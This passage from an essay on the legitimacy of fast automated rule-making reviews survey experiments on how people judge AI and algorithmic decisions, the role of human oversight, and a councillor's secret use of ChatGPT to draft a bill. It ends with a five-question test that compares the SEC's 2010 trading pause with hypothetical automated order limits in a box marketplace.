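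The harm caused by delay therefore justifies acting early, but not making a permanent rule without consultation. An agency has no right to ignore retailers after the cap just because suppliers had no say before it. It could reasonably limit the harm for a few months while it hears from both sides.

### What people think of decisions by software

Whether people believe a rule-maker is legitimate is a separate question. Researchers can test this with vignettes, giving randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions of a decision and comparing the groups' ratings.

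In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an experiment about a decision close to rule-making, the division of the European Union's annual budget. They assigned each of 572 German volunteers to read that EU politicians would decide the budget, that an AI system would decide it alone, or that the AI system would propose a budget for politicians to pass. The budget was identical in all three versions. The table compares the two AI versions' scores, on a five-point scale, with the scores for politicians deciding alone.

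| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

Starke and Lünich found that people thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals when AI alone had chosen it than when politicians had, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Leaving the final decision to politicians removed most of this gap, but people still felt they had less chance to take part. The volunteers were better educated than Germans in general and answered more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so the exact figures may not hold today.

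*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether better procedure could close such a gap. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man who is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The judge or arbitrator was either a person or an algorithm, and the researchers described both as highly competent. In some versions the man had a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In some versions the reasoning followed a flowchart, so he could work out how much each factor had counted.

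People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than a human judge's on a seven-point scale. The gap was about the same in a case about a camera as in one about a prison sentence. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation judging by the reported standard errors. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30, and neither effect differed significantly between human and algorithmic judges.

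An algorithm that offered both improvements scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither, but a human judge who offered both would still score higher. The first comparison is realistic in some settings, since a supplier with one cancelled order may have to choose between a hearing before software and no hearing at all.

Chen and colleagues also estimated what caused the gap in the bail case. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more than half of it, and the feeling that John had no voice only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions. If the estimates are right, people may come to accept automated judges as evidence of their accuracy accumulates.

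### Important decisions and human overseers

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin compared decisions of different importance. They paid 294 Americans to rate decisions by software and 305 to rate similar decisions by people, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each person read 30 vignettes about mending potholes, funding schools, sending out police patrols, providing health services or granting parole, in which the decisions had error rates between 10 and 50 per cent.

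Ratings of the software fell as the decisions became more important, from an average of 2 for potholes to −13 for parole. Most of this drop had nothing to do with automation, because ratings of human decision-makers fell too. With other factors held constant, parole scored 14 points below potholes when software decided and 10 points below when humans did. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered ratings by 15 points for human decision-makers and 11 points for software.

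Oversight had a larger effect. Software with no safeguards averaged −26, compared with −9 for human decisions. Software averaged −4 if the organisation told citizens about it, and 9 if the organisation hired a professional to oversee it. Oversight made little difference for potholes but a large difference for parole, policing and health.

Waldman and Martin varied oversight and error rates independently. Adding an overseer to unsupervised software raised ratings about as much as cutting its error rate by 32 percentage points, although nothing in the vignettes suggested that the overseer had prevented any mistakes. A marketplace could therefore probably get the same increase by appointing an overseer who approves every decision.

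First impressions may not last either. In a more recent survey experiment on AI in tax, welfare and policing, people who read about efficiency gains trusted the institutions more but felt they had less control over them. When the experiment drew attention to the risks that people might be unable to understand the decisions, challenge them or take the task back from the software, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

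### Software that helps to make rules

There is less evidence about using AI to make rules than about using it to apply them, which is mostly what judges and parole boards do. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports surveys in Britain and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted letting machines make democratic decisions. In the budget experiment, too, people objected much less when politicians had the final say. Some political scientists defend the same boundary on principle. They argue that algorithms can help officials work out how to reach a given goal, but that citizens learn what their goals should be through democratic politics, and an algorithm that optimises for a fixed goal can't do that for them.

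In practice the boundary is easy to cross unnoticed. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, used ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. His colleagues passed it unanimously. He waited until it became law to tell them how he had written it, Unbias the News reports. Sanders and Schneier (2025) point out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI could enter law-making this way without any change in legislative procedure, because only one legislator or assistant needs to use it.

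The water-meter law has a good claim to legitimacy. Elected councillors could read every word before they voted, and legislators have long accepted drafts from lobbyists and civil servants. It is still fair to complain about the secrecy, since councillors who had known that ChatGPT wrote the draft might have checked it more carefully. That complaint would be much stronger for an 800-page bill that nobody had time to read.

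Citizens can use the same tools to propose rules. *Prompting Democracy*, a registered field experiment, uses an Italian platform launched in April 2026. People there write policy proposals alone or with an AI assistant, and others discuss and vote on them. The experiment should help show whether people discount a proposal when they know AI helped write it.

### Why approval is not authority

High ratings don't give anyone a right to make rules. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that someone who calls facial recognition by the police illegitimate is not making a claim about what other people believe. Public opinion can also be mistaken, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron, which were respected until their misconduct became known. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated decisions, because software looks objective, companies keep its workings secret,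 and people stop questioning a service once they rely on it every day.

Low ratings don't prove a lack of authority either. Respondents in Starke and Lünich's experiment gave the existing system of EU politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for participation, but people who feel left out of a decision may still be obliged to respect it.

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources of a right to decide: consent, reasons that everyone could accept, and democratic authorisation. They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. Consent often fails because people can't understand an automated system or can't avoid it. A box supplier may have agreed to a marketplace's terms, for example, but that agreement means little if most of the supplier's customers buy only there.

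Perceptions of legitimacy still matter because rules depend on cooperation. Even a tribunal with the right to rule on mass ordering would achieve nothing if suppliers ignored it.

The vignettes are also a poor guide to what people would think of rules for agents. A bail decision affects one person, and readers can imagine being John, but a cap on orders affects hundreds of firms that most people never think about. Waldman and Martin could give their software an error rate because readers would accept that some patients had been wrongly denied care. Nobody can state an error rate for a cap on mass ordering while people disagree about what the right cap would be, so accuracy, which seemed to matter most in the bail case, has no clear meaning for such a rule.

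The alternatives also differ, since John would get a human judge if the state gave up its algorithm, while suppliers who rejected a fast rule might get no rule for two years. A more relevant experiment would question suppliers and retailers, and vary how long a rule takes, how much suppliers lose in the meantime, who makes the rule and whether it expires. If suppliers preferred a cap set by software next week to a court's ruling in two years, that would be evidence that delay damages perceived legitimacy, though retailers could still deny that the software's owner had any right to bind them.

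### Five questions for a fast rule-maker

These arguments suggest a short test for any scheme that makes rules quickly. The first question is who authorised the rule-maker, because neither expertise nor approval in a survey gives anyone a right to bind others. The second is who could be heard. Opening a consultation to everyone is not enough, because software can now write thousands of plausible objections. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* warns that foreign states could flood a consultation this way and drown out genuine replies. An agency that received 400 letters from suppliers and 40,000 from one retailer's agent would have to check who sent them before drawing conclusions from the numbers.

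One question, drawn from Fuller's requirements, is whether the rule was public before anyone applied it. By Danaher's argument, the reasons for it should be public too. Another question is whether a person can contest the rule and get it reversed. This requires an official with the power to change the outcome, which the nominal overseer in the vignettes lacks. The last question is when the rule expires. An expiry date makes it easier to justify acting before a full consultation.

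The table applies the test to the trading pause that the SEC approved after the 2010 crash and to a hypothetical automated scheme in a private marketplace for boxes. Every hour, the marketplace's software sets each buyer's limit on simultaneous orders, as in Casey and Niblett's microdirectives.

| Question | Trading pause, 2010 | Hourly limits on box orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the rule-maker? | Congress, which gave the SEC power over exchanges | Nobody outside the marketplace |
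| Who could be heard? | Anyone who commented within about three weeks | Nobody |
| Was the rule public before use? | Yes, with reasons | Buyers see their own limit, but the formula is secret |
| Can a person contest and reverse it? | The rule, yes; a single five-minute pause, not in time | Only if the marketplace agrees |
| When does it lapse? | December 2010, unless renewed | Each limit after an hour, but the scheme never |

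The trading pause does well, and it took only 35 days to introduce. Its weakest point is the short comment period, which is partly justified by the expiry date. But the SEC kept extending the trial until a new system replaced it in 2013. That system was also a trial, and the SEC made it permanent only in 2019. A trader who lost money in a mistaken pause could not have had it reversed within five minutes. That seems acceptable for a short delay that applied to everyone, but it would not be for a debt notice or a ban from a marketplace.

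The hourly limits do badly on every question, even if they reduce suppliers' losses. Most of these faults come from how the marketplace runs the scheme, and the marketplace could correct them without giving up the software. A state agency could authorise limits between three and 20 orders, and consult retailers and suppliers on the formula instead of each hour's limit. It could then publish the formula and the reasons for it, give a named official the power to suspend it, and let it expire after six months. The software would still change the limits every hour, but only within bounds that people had debated.

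Publishing the formula would help retailers get around it. Chen and colleagues note that people can game a transparent system when it measures a stand-in for what matters legally. The number of simultaneous orders is a stand-in for suppliers' losses, and a retailer could stay under the limit by dividing its orders among several accounts. Charging for stock that a buyer reserves and doesn't take would be harder to game, because it targets the loss itself. Retailers and suppliers would probably need months to agree on the charge, so the agency might have to start with a crude temporary cap.
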